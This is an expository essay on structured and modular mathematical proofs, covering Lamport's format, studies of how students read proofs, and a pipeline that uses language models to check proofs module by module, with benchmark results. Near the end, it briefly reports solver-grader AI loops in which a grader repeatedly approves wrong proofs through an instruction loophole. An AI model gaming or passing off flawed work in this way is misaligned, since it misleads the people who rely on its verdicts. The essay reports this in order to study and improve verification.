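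Fuller and colleagues do not conclude that the format is useless. Their students had years of practice with linear proofs and none with structured ones, and two reviewers of the paper thought the structured prime-number proof was needlessly complicated. The results also apply only partly to Lamport's format. Leron puts a claim on one level and its justification on another, possibly a page away, while Lamport puts the justification directly under the claim, so readers should have to jump around less. But a student who cannot remember what step 2c says will have the same trouble with "by 2.3" in Lamport's format.

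### Changing the reader instead of the text

Another attempt to improve the text used e-Proofs, which are computer slides that show the whole proof, highlight or link parts of it, and play a spoken explanation. Roy, Alcock and Inglis tested them in 2010. According to Fuller and colleagues, students who used an e-Proof did no better than students who read the plain text, and significantly worse than students who saw the proof in a lecture. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, by Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, reports instead that the e-Proof readers retained less than the readers of plain text. I would trust this second account on the comparison with plain text, because Alcock and Inglis also ran the experiment. In both accounts, the extra explanation did not help.

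Roy and his co-authors suspected that the e-Proofs explained so much that students no longer needed to produce explanations of their own. Hodds and colleagues therefore left the proofs unchanged and developed a 15 to 20 minute training for students instead. It teaches them to pick out the key idea in each line of a proof and to explain the line using earlier lines or things they already know.

In the first of three experiments, 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University studied either the training slides or a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. They then read a linear proof of the theorem about triadic primes that Fuller and colleagues had used. The trained students averaged 18.2 out of 28 on a comprehension test, against 14.2 for the others, a difference of almost one standard deviation. They also gave about twice as many real explanations when they talked through the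 proof (11.5 against 5.8 on average).

The second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students. After the training, students looked longer at each point and moved their eyes between the lines of the proof more often, which earlier work had found to be typical of mathematicians. The third used a paper booklet with 107 first-year students in ordinary calculus lectures. The effect was smaller, about 0.4 standard deviations on the day, and still about 0.35 twenty days later.

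The training is similar to Lamport's advice that authors imagine a child who keeps asking "Why?", except that in the training the reader has to answer. A structured proof gives the reader every reason, which the author had to find. If Hodds and colleagues are right about how people learn from proofs, the author may gain more understanding from the format than the reader does.

### Understanding a proof and finding its errors

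Grading a proof is a different task from learning from it. A reader can choose the right summary of Kelley's proof, and even adapt its method to another problem, without noticing that f does not do what Kelley claims. A reader can also find a false step without grasping the main idea.

In the experiments by Fuller and colleagues and by Hodds and colleagues, students answered questions about what a proof meant and how it worked, but not about whether it was correct. Hodds and colleagues suggest that students overlook errors because they read too superficially. They cite studies in which undergraduates accepted arguments that proved only the converse of the statement, and one in which some students accepted an argument after finding a logical flaw in it. If superficial reading is the cause, their training might help students catch more errors, but they did not test this.

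In a controlled test, researchers would write proofs with known errors both as prose and in numbered steps, assign the versions to graders at random, and measure the graders' recall and precision in finding the errors and the time they took. Both versions would need to give the same reasons, so that the effect of the numbering could be separated from the effect of extra detail. Lamport's anecdotes about finding errors don't separate these effects. Researchers have tested AI graders on proofs divided into modules, but the results may not hold for people.

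### Objections and Lamport's replies

The oldest complaint about structured proofs is that they are long. Lamport agrees that they are longer, mainly, he says, because they contain more detail. He replies that the shortest proof is always the one left as an exercise for the reader. For Spivak's corollary, the version with a reason under every step took about 40% more vertical space than the prose proof.

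Others object that a list of steps does not explain why a proof works. Lamport answers that prose proofs rarely do so either, and that these critics confuse a proof with a proof sketch. He was less sure in 1993, when he conceded that the format did not seem ideal for readers who want the important ideas without the details. He thought better sketches might be enough, or perhaps a better way to annotate proofs.

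In the later paper, Lamport writes that every objection he can recall from his lectures was essentially emotional. That description fits the claim that a proof should be great literature, which he dismisses as nonsense, but not a referee's criticism of one of his own papers. The referee found the style of the long proofs "very tedious" and complained that they did not separate trivial manipulations from surprising steps. The complaint is reasonable, because a numbered list gives a line of algebra the same weight as the idea on which the theorem depends. Lamport accepted that the proofs were too detailed for the journal's readers and that sketches would have made them easier to read.

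The editor moved the proofs to an online appendix and, because none of the first reviewers had read them, found another referee to do so. This referee called the hierarchical structure very helpful when read from the top down, and wrote that it "might well be the only way to present long proofs" in a detailed and readable form. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) cites the complaint about tedium as a sign that structured proofs do not necessarily make the reader's job easier. It describes the referee who complained as having read one of the proofs, but by Lamport's account that referee had not.

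The two referees probably disagreed mostly because they were doing different jobs. One wanted techniques that the journal's readers could use, while the other had to check the proofs. Both wanted a short description of the idea at the start. Treating every step equally may even help with checking, because Kelley's mistake is in a claim that he thought the reader could simply observe.

### Why few mathematicians adopted the style

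In 1993, Lamport expected mathematicians to like structured proofs once somebody persuaded them to try. He had heard that mathematicians are embarrassed to learn that they have published false theorems. He was more pessimistic about computer scientists, who often seemed to him glad that a referee had missed an error, because otherwise they would have had one less publication.

By 2011 Lamport thought he had asked for too much at once. Mathematicians had to learn a new layout and a higher standard of rigour together, which was too hard for most of them. His later paper therefore separates the two and invites authors to begin by adding structure to a proof they already have. In a note on that paper, he recalls that the audience for the accompanying talk was calmer than the one twenty years before and open to the idea that he had something interesting to say, but still not ready to change how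 they wrote their own proofs.

Lamport met similar resistance at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, after winning the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. According to Scientific American, some mathematicians felt strongly that hierarchical proofs would damage the beauty of their work. Others thought the technique might suit simple proofs in teaching but could not work for complicated research. Lamport, by contrast, adopted the format because his proofs had become complicated, and he would not normally structure a proof as short as Spivak's. His own long proofs are mostly about algorithms, though, and he describes such proofs as mathematically shallow with many details to check. A proof that depends mainly on one difficult idea may gain less.

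*Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* adds that mathematicians do not usually construct proofs as strict hierarchies. An author would therefore have to add the structure afterwards, as extra work.

Mathematicians probably have less incentive to write structured proofs than people who work on algorithms. Lamport notes that forgetting to say that a set must be nonempty is a trivial omission in a mathematical theorem. The mistakes that he and Abadi found in the first set of proofs did not make any of the theorems false. A mathematician who makes such a mistake has published a true theorem with a faulty proof, and may never hear about the error.

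## How a proof is split into modules that can be checked separately

A reader who doubts step 3.3.4 of a structured proof may have to look at many other parts of the proof. Barkallah and colleagues designed the pseudo-formal format, introduced in May 2026, to avoid this. It divides a proof into modules, and whoever checks a module reads only that module, the premises in force there and the statements of the results it uses. The format was designed with language models in mind, because they tend to do worse as their input gets longer, an effect that researchers call context rot. A person could check the modules in the same way.

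### Premises, conclusion and proof

A module is a triple (P, c, π), where P is a set of premises, c is a conclusion and π is a proof of c. All three are written in ordinary text. A pseudo-formal proof is a list of modules with two graphs. One graph records which modules each proof invokes, and the other records which modules inherit premises from which.

As an example, take the theorem that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime number p greater than 3. (For p = 5 the number is 24, and for p = 7 it is 48.) A pseudo-formal proof could have five modules:

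```
Theorem
  Premises:   p is a prime number greater than 3.
  Conclusion: 24 divides p² − 1.
  Proof:      Propositions 2 and 3 show that 8 and 3 divide p² − 1.
              Since 8 and 3 have no common factor greater than 1,
              their product, 24, also divides p² − 1.
```

Proposition 1
  Premises:   k and m are whole numbers, and k > 0.
  Conclusion: k divides one of m, m + 1, ..., m + k − 1.
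  Proof:      Let r be the remainder on dividing m by k. If r = 0,
              take m. Otherwise take m + k − r.

Proposition 2
  Premises:   those of the Theorem.
  Conclusion: 8 divides p² − 1.
  Proof:      By Proposition 1, 4 divides one of p − 1, p, p + 1, p + 2.
              By Lemma 2.1, p is odd, so 4 divides p − 1 or p + 1. The
              other is even, so 8 divides (p − 1)(p + 1) = p² − 1.

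Lemma 2.1
  Premises:   those of Proposition 2.
  Conclusion: p is odd.
  Proof:      2 is the only even prime.

Proposition 3
  Premises:   those of the Theorem.
  Conclusion: 3 divides p² − 1.
  Proof:      By Proposition 1, 3 divides one of p − 1, p, p + 1. It does
              not divide p, so it divides (p − 1)(p + 1) = p² − 1.
```

To check Proposition 3, a reader needs its text, the theorem's premise about p, and the premises and conclusion of Proposition 1. The reader has to confirm that Proposition 1 applies, which it does because 3 and p − 1 are whole numbers and 3 is positive. Someone else can check the proof of Proposition 1, and Proposition 2 is not needed.

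### The invocation graph and the scope forest

The invocation graph G is a dependency graph, with an arrow from each module to every module whose conclusion its proof invokes. In the drawing, every line runs down to the invoked module:

```
            Theorem
           /       \
      Prop. 2     Prop. 3
      /     \       /
Lemma 2.1    Prop. 1
```

The scope forest T has an arrow from one module to another when the first inherits the premises of the second. Here every module inherits from the one above it:

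```
            Theorem          Prop. 1
           /       \
      Prop. 2     Prop. 3
         |
     Lemma 2.1
```

The drawings of G and T look alike because a proposition usually uses the lemmas inside it, and those lemmas inherit its premises. The drawings differ at Proposition 1, which two other modules use in G but which stands alone in T because it does not involve p.

Like any dependency graph, G must have no cycles. T must be a forest, a collection of separate trees, so each module inherits directly from at most one other. If a module could inherit from two, those two might use n differently, one for an even number and the other for an odd one. A module's full premises are its own and those of all its ancestors in T, so Lemma 2.1 inherits the premise about p from the theorem through Proposition 2.

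### Why it is enough to check every module

Suppose a checker has accepted all five modules. Call a module sound if its conclusion holds whenever its full premises hold. Each check then shows that the module is sound if all the modules it invokes are sound. To see this, assume that the module's full premises hold and that the modules it invokes are sound. Wherever its proof invokes another module, the checker has confirmed that the other module's premises hold at that point, so the other module's conclusion holds. The checker has also confirmed the remaining steps, so the module's own conclusion follows.

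Since G has no cycles, the modules can be listed so that each comes after the ones it invokes, for example Proposition 1, Lemma 2.1, Proposition 2, Proposition 3, Theorem. The first module invokes no others, so it is sound. Each later module invokes only modules already known to be sound, so it is sound too. By induction, the theorem follows.

The induction fails if modules cite each other in a cycle. For example, if module A concludes that 0 = 1 "by B" and module B concludes that 1 = 0 "by A", each module passes a check that assumes the other is correct, yet both conclusions are false.

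The argument depends on several assumptions, and Barkallah and colleagues have a safeguard of some kind for most of them:

| Assumption | What it requires | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | The checker accepts a module only if the proof really establishes the conclusion | Short inputs and repeated runs |
| No circularity | G has no cycles | Modules may not rely on later ones at the same level |
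| Complete declarations | No proof invokes a module that G leaves out | In research-level proofs, a list of invoked modules after each proof |
| Visible premises | The checker sees every premise of an invoked module | The checker reads the premises as well as the conclusion |
| Constant meaning | A term means the same in both modules | The checker compares the definitions |
| True outside facts | Results from the literature are true and apply here | In research-level proofs, a web search for the exact statement |
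| Right theorem | The top module states the theorem in question, with no extra premises | In research-level proofs, a separate comparison with the problem |

These assumptions imply that the theorem is true. Conclusions about an original prose proof also require faithfulness, meaning that the modules contain the original argument, including any errors.

A checker needs to see the premises of the modules a proof invokes as well as their conclusions. Without the premises, it could not know, for example, that a lemma about n holds only when n is even. This requirement is easy to overlook, and the first version of Barkallah and colleagues' paper formally defined a checker's input to include only the conclusions, although it described the actual model calls as including the premises too. The current definition includes both.

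Even the current definition leaves out the premises that an invoked module inherits. This is harmless when a module invokes its own lemma or a neighbour at the same level, because their inherited premises are already in the checker's input. But the rules for research-level proofs also let a proposition cite a lemma from inside an earlier proposition, which Lamport's rules forbid. If the earlier proposition has its own assumption, the checker of the later proposition sees that assumption only if the lemma restates it.

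### How much one check has to read

Barkallah and colleagues call a pseudo-formal proof good if every module has length at most L and at most D ancestors in the scope forest, for fixed numbers L and D. They prove that each check then needs context of order L(L + D + 1), regardless of the number of modules.

The bound comes from adding up what the checker reads:

- The module itself has length at most L.
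- The premises of its ancestors add at most D × L.
- The premises and conclusions of the invoked modules add at most L × L. Each has length at most L, and there are at most L of them because naming one takes at least one character.

The sum is L(L + D + 1). To connect this count to language models, the rest of the proof assumes that the checking procedure takes time proportional to the length of its input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a Transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) of fixed size can imitate such a procedure. One such Transformer can check every module, with one call for each, and the working it writes out only multiplies the bound by a constant.

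The bound is loose. If modules have at most 3,000 characters and 3 ancestors, it is about 9 million characters, while a proof with 200 such modules has at most 600,000 in total. The bound is this large because its L × L term allows for a module that invokes thousands of others. If no module invokes more than five, the bound falls to (1 + 3 + 5) × 3,000 = 27,000 characters. Barkallah and colleagues advise keeping modules short and having them invoke few others, but the basic definition does not require this, so an author could put a whole proof into a single module.

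The theorem limits what a checker must read but not how often it errs. The Transformer reproduces the original procedure, including its mistakes. Barkallah and colleagues expect shorter inputs to lead to fewer mistakes because of context rot, which is an empirical observation about models and not part of the proof.

Splitting a proof also gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If a correct proof has 50 modules and the checker wrongly rejects each with probability 2%, independently of the others, it will reject at least one 64% of the time. Rejecting a proof whenever one module fails would therefore be a bad idea.

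### An olympiad proof with a bad inference

Most proofs are not written in modules, so Barkallah and colleagues built a pipeline that starts from a proof written in prose. A language model with no extra training does each step. Their example is a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The problem concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for all x and y, f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). Let S be the set of all values of f(r) + f(−r). Contestants had to find the largest possible size of S, which is 2. For example, if f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number, then f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is a whole number and −2 otherwise.

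The rewritten solution has six propositions. Lemma 4.2 states that if d is a nonzero element of S, then −d is not in S. Proposition 5 states that S has at most two elements, and its Lemma 5.1 states that at most one element of S is nonzero. The proof of Lemma 5.1 begins with the claim that Lemma 4.2 implies that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign.

Lemma 4.2 does not imply this. It rules out 2 and −2 together, but it allows 2 and −3.

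Lemma 5.1 is nevertheless true. Chen (2024) proves it in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* without mentioning signs. Write x → y if f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y. By the condition on f, x → y or y → x for any x and y, so in particular x → x. Chen shows that if s → r and f(r) + f(−r) is not 0, then f(r) + f(−r) = f(f(s)) − s. Now take any a and b for which f(a) + f(−a) and f(b) + f(−b) are both nonzero, and suppose that a → b (if not, swap them). Since a → a and a → b, both values equal f(f(a)) − a. So f(x) + f(−x) takes at most one nonzero value.

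The example is a hard test because everything the solution tries to prove is true. A model that can produce an argument like Chen's could easily fill in that argument without reporting that it is missing from the solution.

### Rewriting without repairing

In the first step, a model rewrites the prose as modules and tags each statement and proof, and a program builds the tree from the tags. Competition proofs have at most three levels: theorem, propositions and lemmas. In those proofs, the theorem's proof may cite only propositions, and a proposition's proof may cite only its own lemmas and earlier propositions. Research-level proofs may have two further levels, claims and facts. The model may not create a proposition that merely restates the theorem, since this would add a module without dividing the work.

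The instructions tell the model to keep the original wording where possible and "do not repair, optimize, strengthen, or silently fix the proof". For the research-level proofs from First Proof, Barkallah and colleagues made the rules stricter:

- Add nothing. If the original asserts a step without a reason, the module must do the same, or its proof must consist of the word "None".
- Drop nothing. Worked examples, side remarks and admissions that the proof is incomplete all have to appear somewhere.
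- Keep the author's stance. A false claim that the author states with confidence stays confident, and a hedged claim stays hedged.
- Keep the order of reasoning. If the author derives two facts one after the other, the rewriter may not derive them together, because some errors appear only step by step.

In the olympiad example, the rewriter has to leave the bad inference in the proof of Lemma 5.1. If the rewriter strengthened Lemma 4.2 to "all nonzero elements of S have the same sign", that inference would pass the check and the error would move into Lemma 4.2.

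The next step is to check that the modules are faithful to the original proof. For competition proofs, the model compares each module with the original in a separate call, looking for claims that have become stronger or weaker, missing or added arguments, notation that has changed its meaning, misreadings, and assumptions with the wrong scope. Barkallah and colleagues tell it not to judge whether the original is correct. For First Proof solutions, the rewrite is also checked as a whole for problems such as missing definitions or an "almost every" that has become "every".

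If the check finds a discrepancy, the rewriter tries again with a list of the problems. It gets three attempts for a competition proof and five for a research paper from arXiv. If the last attempt still has discrepancies but the program can read its tags, the pipeline continues with it. If the program can read none of the five attempts at an arXiv paper, that run reports no errors, just as it would for a perfect paper.

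### Checking one module

The model then checks each module in a separate call, where it also receives two groups of statements. The first group contains the module's ancestors, which explain the notation and assumptions. Barkallah and colleagues warn the model that these statements are unverified and that it must not rely on them. The second group contains the results that the proof may invoke, which the model should accept as true.

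Lemma 5.1 shows why the model must keep the groups separate. The lemma helps prove its parent, Proposition 5, which states that S has at most two elements. Since 0 always belongs to S, Lemma 5.1 would follow at once from Proposition 5, but that argument would be circular. Lamport avoids the same mistake by forbidding citations of step 3.3 in the proof of step 3.3.4.

When a proof uses an accepted result, the model has to list the result's assumptions and confirm that each one holds. In the olympiad example, it compared Lemma 4.2 with how Lemma 5.1 uses it and gave the module 0 on the olympiad's 0-to-7 scale, on the grounds that 2 and −3 could both belong to S. Propositions 1 to 4 each got 7.

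In the current pipeline for competition proofs, the model also sorts each error into one of three classes. A genuine gap needs a substantive new argument. An acceptable elision leaves out a justification that an expert would not need. A local repair is a wrong justification that a small correction can fix.

Lemma 5.1 has a genuine gap, because a correct proof needs something like Chen's argument. In the July 2024 version of Chen's notes, by contrast, one line of the proof ends in s where the calculation gives f(s), and correcting that line is enough to repair the proof.

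For First Proof solutions, the model can also search the web. It must find the exact statement of every theorem the proof cites from the literature and check its hypotheses one at a time. If it cannot confirm a hypothesis, it must reject the module. It must also look for a counterexample to the module's claim. If the proof of a module is "None", the model tries to fill the gap using routine mathematics and the statements it was given, and accepts the module if it succeeds.

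### Weighing the errors and repeating the run

A further call, the calibrator, receives the original proof, the rewritten proof and the reported errors. It decides which errors are real and which the rewriting introduced. Its instructions also set how strict the verdict should be, since an author about to publish might want to hear about every ambiguity, while a competition grader might not.

The calibrator's permissions differ between experiments. For competition proofs and arXiv papers, it may dismiss an objection as mathematically wrong, and it may add errors that the module checks missed. For First Proof solutions, it may dismiss an objection only by quoting a passage of the original that supplies the missing reasoning, and it may not add any errors. The stricter rules for First Proof prevent the calibrator from dismissing a genuine error because the proof looks plausible overall, but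 they also force it to pass on a false alarm whenever the module checker has made a mathematical mistake.

The bound on context keeps inputs short only for the module checks. The calibrator, the rewriter and the faithfulness checker all read the whole original proof, so a long proof can still cause trouble at those stages.

Finally, the pipeline runs k times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it. Barkallah and colleagues took this rule from earlier work by Yanxing Huang and others, who found that it works well for checking mathematics. Suppose a single run finds a particular error with probability 60% and wrongly rejects a correct proof with probability 5%. If the runs are independent, four of them find the error 97% of the time but reject the correct proof 19% of the time. When the output is a list of errors, the pipeline combines the lists from all the runs, so recall can only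 rise as k grows, while precision usually falls.

The runs are not really independent, because the same model does all of them and may make the same mistake each time. For competition proofs and arXiv papers, each run at least starts with a new rewrite. To save money on the First Proof solutions, Barkallah and colleagues rewrote each one only once and repeated the later steps. If that rewrite silently repairs a gap in the original proof, repeating the module checks will not reveal it.

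## What experiments show about checking proofs module by module

Barkallah and colleagues compared their pipeline with a simpler baseline on three sets of proofs. In the baseline, the same model reads the whole proof in a single call and lists its errors. Both methods run several times on each proof, and a method gets credit for an error if any of its runs reports it.

| | Competition proofs | arXiv papers | First Proof solutions |
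|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Hard2Verify | ArxivMathGradingBench | FirstProofGradingBench |
| Size | 200 proofs, 1,860 steps | 100 papers, 109 known errors | 16 proofs, 24 known errors |
| Model | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
| Recall | About 90% for both methods | Higher for the pipeline, but both miss roughly 40% | 66% for the pipeline, 54% for the baseline |
| False reports | 28% fewer per proof for the pipeline | Fewer for the pipeline | Precision 77% for the pipeline, 76% for the baseline |

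The figures for the first two sets come from eight runs, and those for the First Proof solutions from a single run.

### Competition proofs

Shrey Pandit and others built Hard2Verify from proofs that leading AI models wrote for 80 problems at the level of olympiads and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. The proofs come in numbered steps, and people marked each step right or wrong. The baseline gives a verdict on each step. In the pipeline, the rewriter isn't given the step numbers, but the calibrator is, and it turns the module reports into verdicts on the original steps.

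The two methods found about the same share of the wrong steps, and the pipeline flagged fewer correct steps as wrong. The count of wrong steps is a little misleading because a step also counts as wrong if it rests on an earlier error. A mistake in step 3 of a ten-step proof can make eight steps wrong, and a grader that notices it and rejects everything from there on is credited with finding all eight.

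The pipeline's advantage is less clear when the grader only has to accept or reject whole proofs, rejecting any proof in which it has flagged a step. The pipeline caught many more of the flawed proofs than the baseline, but its precision was not clearly better. Fewer false flags do not always mean fewer wrongly rejected proofs. For example, a grader that wrongly flags six steps in one correct proof rejects only that proof, while a grader that wrongly flags one step in each of four correct proofs rejects all four. The 28% is therefore more useful to an author working through a list of reported errors than to someone who needs a yes or no on thousands of AI proofs.

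### Papers whose authors later corrected an error

To collect errors from real research, Barkallah and colleagues looked for mathematics papers on arXiv whose authors had posted a new version with a note about a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. A text search and a small model picked out candidates, and the researchers checked these by hand until they had 100 papers. The graders read the version from before the correction. (The appendix on the dataset describes a final set of 35 papers. This is probably a remnant of an earlier draft, since the cost accounts cover 100.)

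The notes usually give only the location of an error. In one note, Giovanni Forni acknowledges a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1, so the benchmark records "Lemma 4.1". GPT-5.4 mini then decides whether a reported error is at or within the recorded location. A grader that objects to something harmless in Lemma 4.1 therefore gets the same credit as one that finds the miscalculation. Listing more locations would make such lucky matches more likely, but the pipeline listed fewer wrong locations than the baseline, so luck probably does not explain its lead.

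The notes also list only the errors the authors know about. If a grader finds another real error, the benchmark counts it as a false report, so the true precision of both methods is at least as high as the measured precision.

The pipeline led at every number of runs, but after eight runs both methods still missed roughly 40% of the recorded errors, a share much larger than the pipeline's lead. The lead grew when Barkallah and colleagues applied a stricter rule to a subset of 35 papers, requiring a report to name exactly the recorded result. The pipeline also led with the smaller and larger versions of GPT-5.4. All the models in the three tests come from OpenAI, so it is unknown whether other companies' models would gain as much.

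### Solutions that mathematicians had refereed

The third benchmark also describes the error at each location. In the second round of First Proof, four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and two or three mathematicians refereed each one. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one system's solutions because its proofs each had many errors, and kept only the remaining solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 13 proofs with serious flaws and 3 that were essentially flawless. GPT-5.5 merged the referees' reports into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with the faulty passage and the reason it is wrong.

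The baseline's prompt was as detailed as the module checker's and gave the same instructions to look up cited theorems and search for counterexamples. In a single run, the pipeline found about three more of the 24 errors than the baseline did, a gap of 12 percentage points. Treating the errors as independent draws gives each recall figure a standard error of about 10 points, so a gap of this size could well be due to chance.

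GPT-5.5 also decided which reported errors matched the referees' errors. Barkallah and colleagues reviewed eight of the pipeline's matches and disagreed with two. If a quarter of the pipeline's 16 or so matches were wrong and all 13 of the baseline's were right, the pipeline would have found about 12 errors and the baseline 13. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have made mistakes only in the pipeline's favor, but the researchers report no similar review of the baseline's matches.

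Three correct proofs are too few to estimate how often either method rejects a correct proof. A grader that rejects half of all correct proofs would still accept all three one time in eight.

### Does the rewriting help, or the splitting?

Barkallah and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the pipeline and ran the variants on Hard2Verify to separate the effect of rewriting a proof as modules from the effect of checking the modules one at a time. None of the variants did as well as the full pipeline.

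| Variant | Result |
|---|---|
| No faithfulness check on the rewrite | Slightly worse than the full pipeline, better than the baseline |
| Rewrite without splitting: one call reads the original steps and all the modules | Better than the baseline at every setting |
| Splitting without a rewrite: one call for each original step, with the whole solution in view | Higher precision but much lower recall than the baseline |
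| The same, but each call sees only the problem and its own step | Worse on both measures than with the whole solution in view |
| Calibrator accepts every module report as true | Worse than the baseline |

Rewriting the proof as modules helps even if the model then reads them all at once, but the module format may not be the reason. In that variant, the model is given the original steps alongside the modules, so it has two versions of the argument, one of them produced by a careful reading. A plain paraphrase might also have helped, but the researchers did not test one.

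Splitting the original text did not help by itself. The step-by-step variant made about as many calls per run as the pipeline, since the solutions average 9.3 steps and their rewrites average 9.9 modules. But it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as the baseline finds in one call. The labelling rule may partly explain this. To notice that step 8 inherits an error from step 3, a call checking step 8 has to recheck the earlier steps, which is the work that splitting was supposed to avoid.

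A step on its own also lacks the assumptions it depends on, which a module declares. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a finer-grained way to track assumptions, in which a model goes through the proof in small substeps and writes out a tree of states. Each state consists of the assumptions that hold at that point and the current goal. The idea comes from Lean, where a proof state contains the same two things.

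Extra spending could also account for some of the gain. On Hard2Verify, eight runs of the pipeline cost $264, about nine times as much as eight runs of the baseline, which cost $30. Barkallah and colleagues say that more baseline runs would not close the gap. The First Proof test supports this claim, since extra runs added almost nothing to the baseline's recall there.

The calibrator's own judgement turned out to be essential. In the variant without it, the calibrator received the same module reports but could only translate them into step numbers. In the full pipeline on Hard2Verify, it also reads the whole original proof and grades every step itself, using the reports as a list of suspicious places to start from. The test therefore does not show that a model can grade well from the modules alone.

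The First Proof test comes closer to showing this. Its stricter calibrator is not allowed to add errors, so the gain in recall must come mostly from the rewriting and the module checks. However, that gain rests on only three errors.

### False alarms add up, and the same errors go unnoticed

The buildup of false alarms explains at least part of the calibrator's importance. If a correct proof has n modules and the checker wrongly flags each one with probability f, independently of the others, the probability that at least one gets a flag is

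1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct modules (f = 2%) and its errors are independent, it will reject at least one module in 18% of correct proofs with 10 modules, which is about the average on Hard2Verify. Eight runs make 80 checks, and if a single rejection is enough to reject the proof, the checker will reject 80% of these correct proofs.

The false flags also make the verdicts on single steps less reliable. A given module has a 15% chance of at least one false flag in eight runs, so a correct proof with ten modules has 1.5 wrongly flagged modules on average. The baseline makes one call per run, in which the model can check each suspected error against the rest of the proof.

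Without a calibrator, eight runs accept 95% of correct ten-module proofs only if the checker raises at most about one false alarm in 1,560 checks. A calibrator that dismisses nine out of ten false alarms lowers the effective false-alarm rate f from 2% to 0.2%, so eight runs reject 15% of correct proofs instead of 80%.

After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors in the arXiv papers. If the runs were independent and each missed an error with probability 60%, all eight would miss it with probability 0.6⁸, which is less than 2%. Independent runs would miss 40% of the errors only if each run found 11% of them.

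The First Proof figures show the same thing more directly. One run of the pipeline missed 34% of the errors, so two independent runs should have missed 12%, but all the runs together still missed 29%. This was partly because they shared one rewrite, but the baseline runs did not depend on a rewrite and improved even less with repetition. Evidently a model notices some errors almost every time and others almost never, and repetition does little to catch the second kind.

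A different model might catch errors that the first one keeps missing. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had graders pick the best of several proofs and found that averaging the scores of different graders generally did no better than using the best grader alone. But averaging can hide an error that only one grader finds, so pooling every reported error might still work better.

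### Splitting a proof by length

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, divide proofs by length instead of by meaning. In their progressive method, the model first checks the whole proof. The next round directs one call to each half of the proof, and the round after that directs one to each quarter. The method stops after any round in which a call reports an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 calls, and a proof with an obvious error needs only one.

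The method was tested on 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, where anything short of full marks counted as flawed. When GPT-5-mini read each proof once, it accepted 92% of the correct ones and rejected about 68% of the flawed ones (inferred from the reported average). With up to three rounds of halving, it accepted 86% of the correct proofs and rejected 84% of the flawed ones.

This loss of correct proofs is much smaller than the formula above predicts. If all seven checks had been independent and as prone to false alarms as the single reading, only 57% of the correct proofs would have passed. Checks of shorter pieces may raise fewer false alarms, but part of the reason is probably that the false alarms often fall on the same proofs. The 80% for eight runs of module checks is therefore probably too pessimistic as well.

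Some of the apparent false alarms were not false. Huang and colleagues reviewed a number of proofs that the benchmark lists as correct and their method had rejected:

| Model | Reviewed | Critical error in the proof | Minor error | Objection was nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

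The reviewers were judging their own method, which may have made them generous. Still, the sharp contrast between the models suggests that a small model needs a calibrator far more than a large one does.

Halving is applied to the original text, so its success seems to contradict the result of Barkallah and colleagues, whose step-by-step variant did not beat the baseline. Mahdavi and colleagues also found no improvement when a model split a proof into steps and judged each one independently, although an earlier group had reported an improvement.

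One difference is that halving adds checks of the pieces to a reading of the whole proof, whereas the step-by-step variants replace that reading. In the full pipeline, the calibrator also reads the whole proof. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also tested a version that checks only pieces of a fixed number of lines. It beat a single reading of the whole proof if the pieces were small enough, though its results varied more between datasets.

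The scoring probably matters too. Huang and colleagues ask only for a verdict on the whole proof, and reject it if any piece is flagged. Barkallah and colleagues use Hard2Verify to score a verdict on every step, including steps whose only fault is relying on an earlier error.

Halving also helped when the grader guided a solver. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points without a grader. It scored 17 when it revised its solutions after 12 parallel readings of the whole proof, and 22 with up to four rounds of halving, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 readings. With only six problems, much of the difference could be luck, and on Problem 5 the solver did better without a grader (6 points against 4).

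### Checking a lemma away from its proof

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check a lemma separately from the proof around it. In many AI systems for olympiad problems, a solver writes a proof, a grader lists its flaws, and the solver revises it. Sometimes this process ends with a proof that is wrong but looks right to the grader, which is usually the same model as the solver. The researchers call this a cognitive well.

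An earlier system of this kind produced solutions to 28 of 30 hard problems that each got full marks from its internal grader five times, but most of them were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the problem to a loophole in the grader's instructions. In a run of their own, the solver wrote that it had not found a complete solution, and the grader still approved the result five times in a row. Checking that each step is sound does not show whether the proof reaches the theorem, so Barkallah and colleagues separately compared the proof with the problem in both methods in the First Proof test.

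When a proof stalls, the system of Dang and colleagues picks out the unproved claims on which the proof depends. It gives each claim and its negation, as separate problems, to solvers that have not seen the proof. If one of them proves the claim, the main solver can use it, and if one proves the negation, the main solver has a reason to abandon the approach.

In their test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 30 problems, the full system scored 55%. Without extracting claims, it scored 34.3%, even though the researchers allowed it up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full system used on its hardest problem. Ten repeated runs with a cheaper model suggest that a single run's score varies by about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

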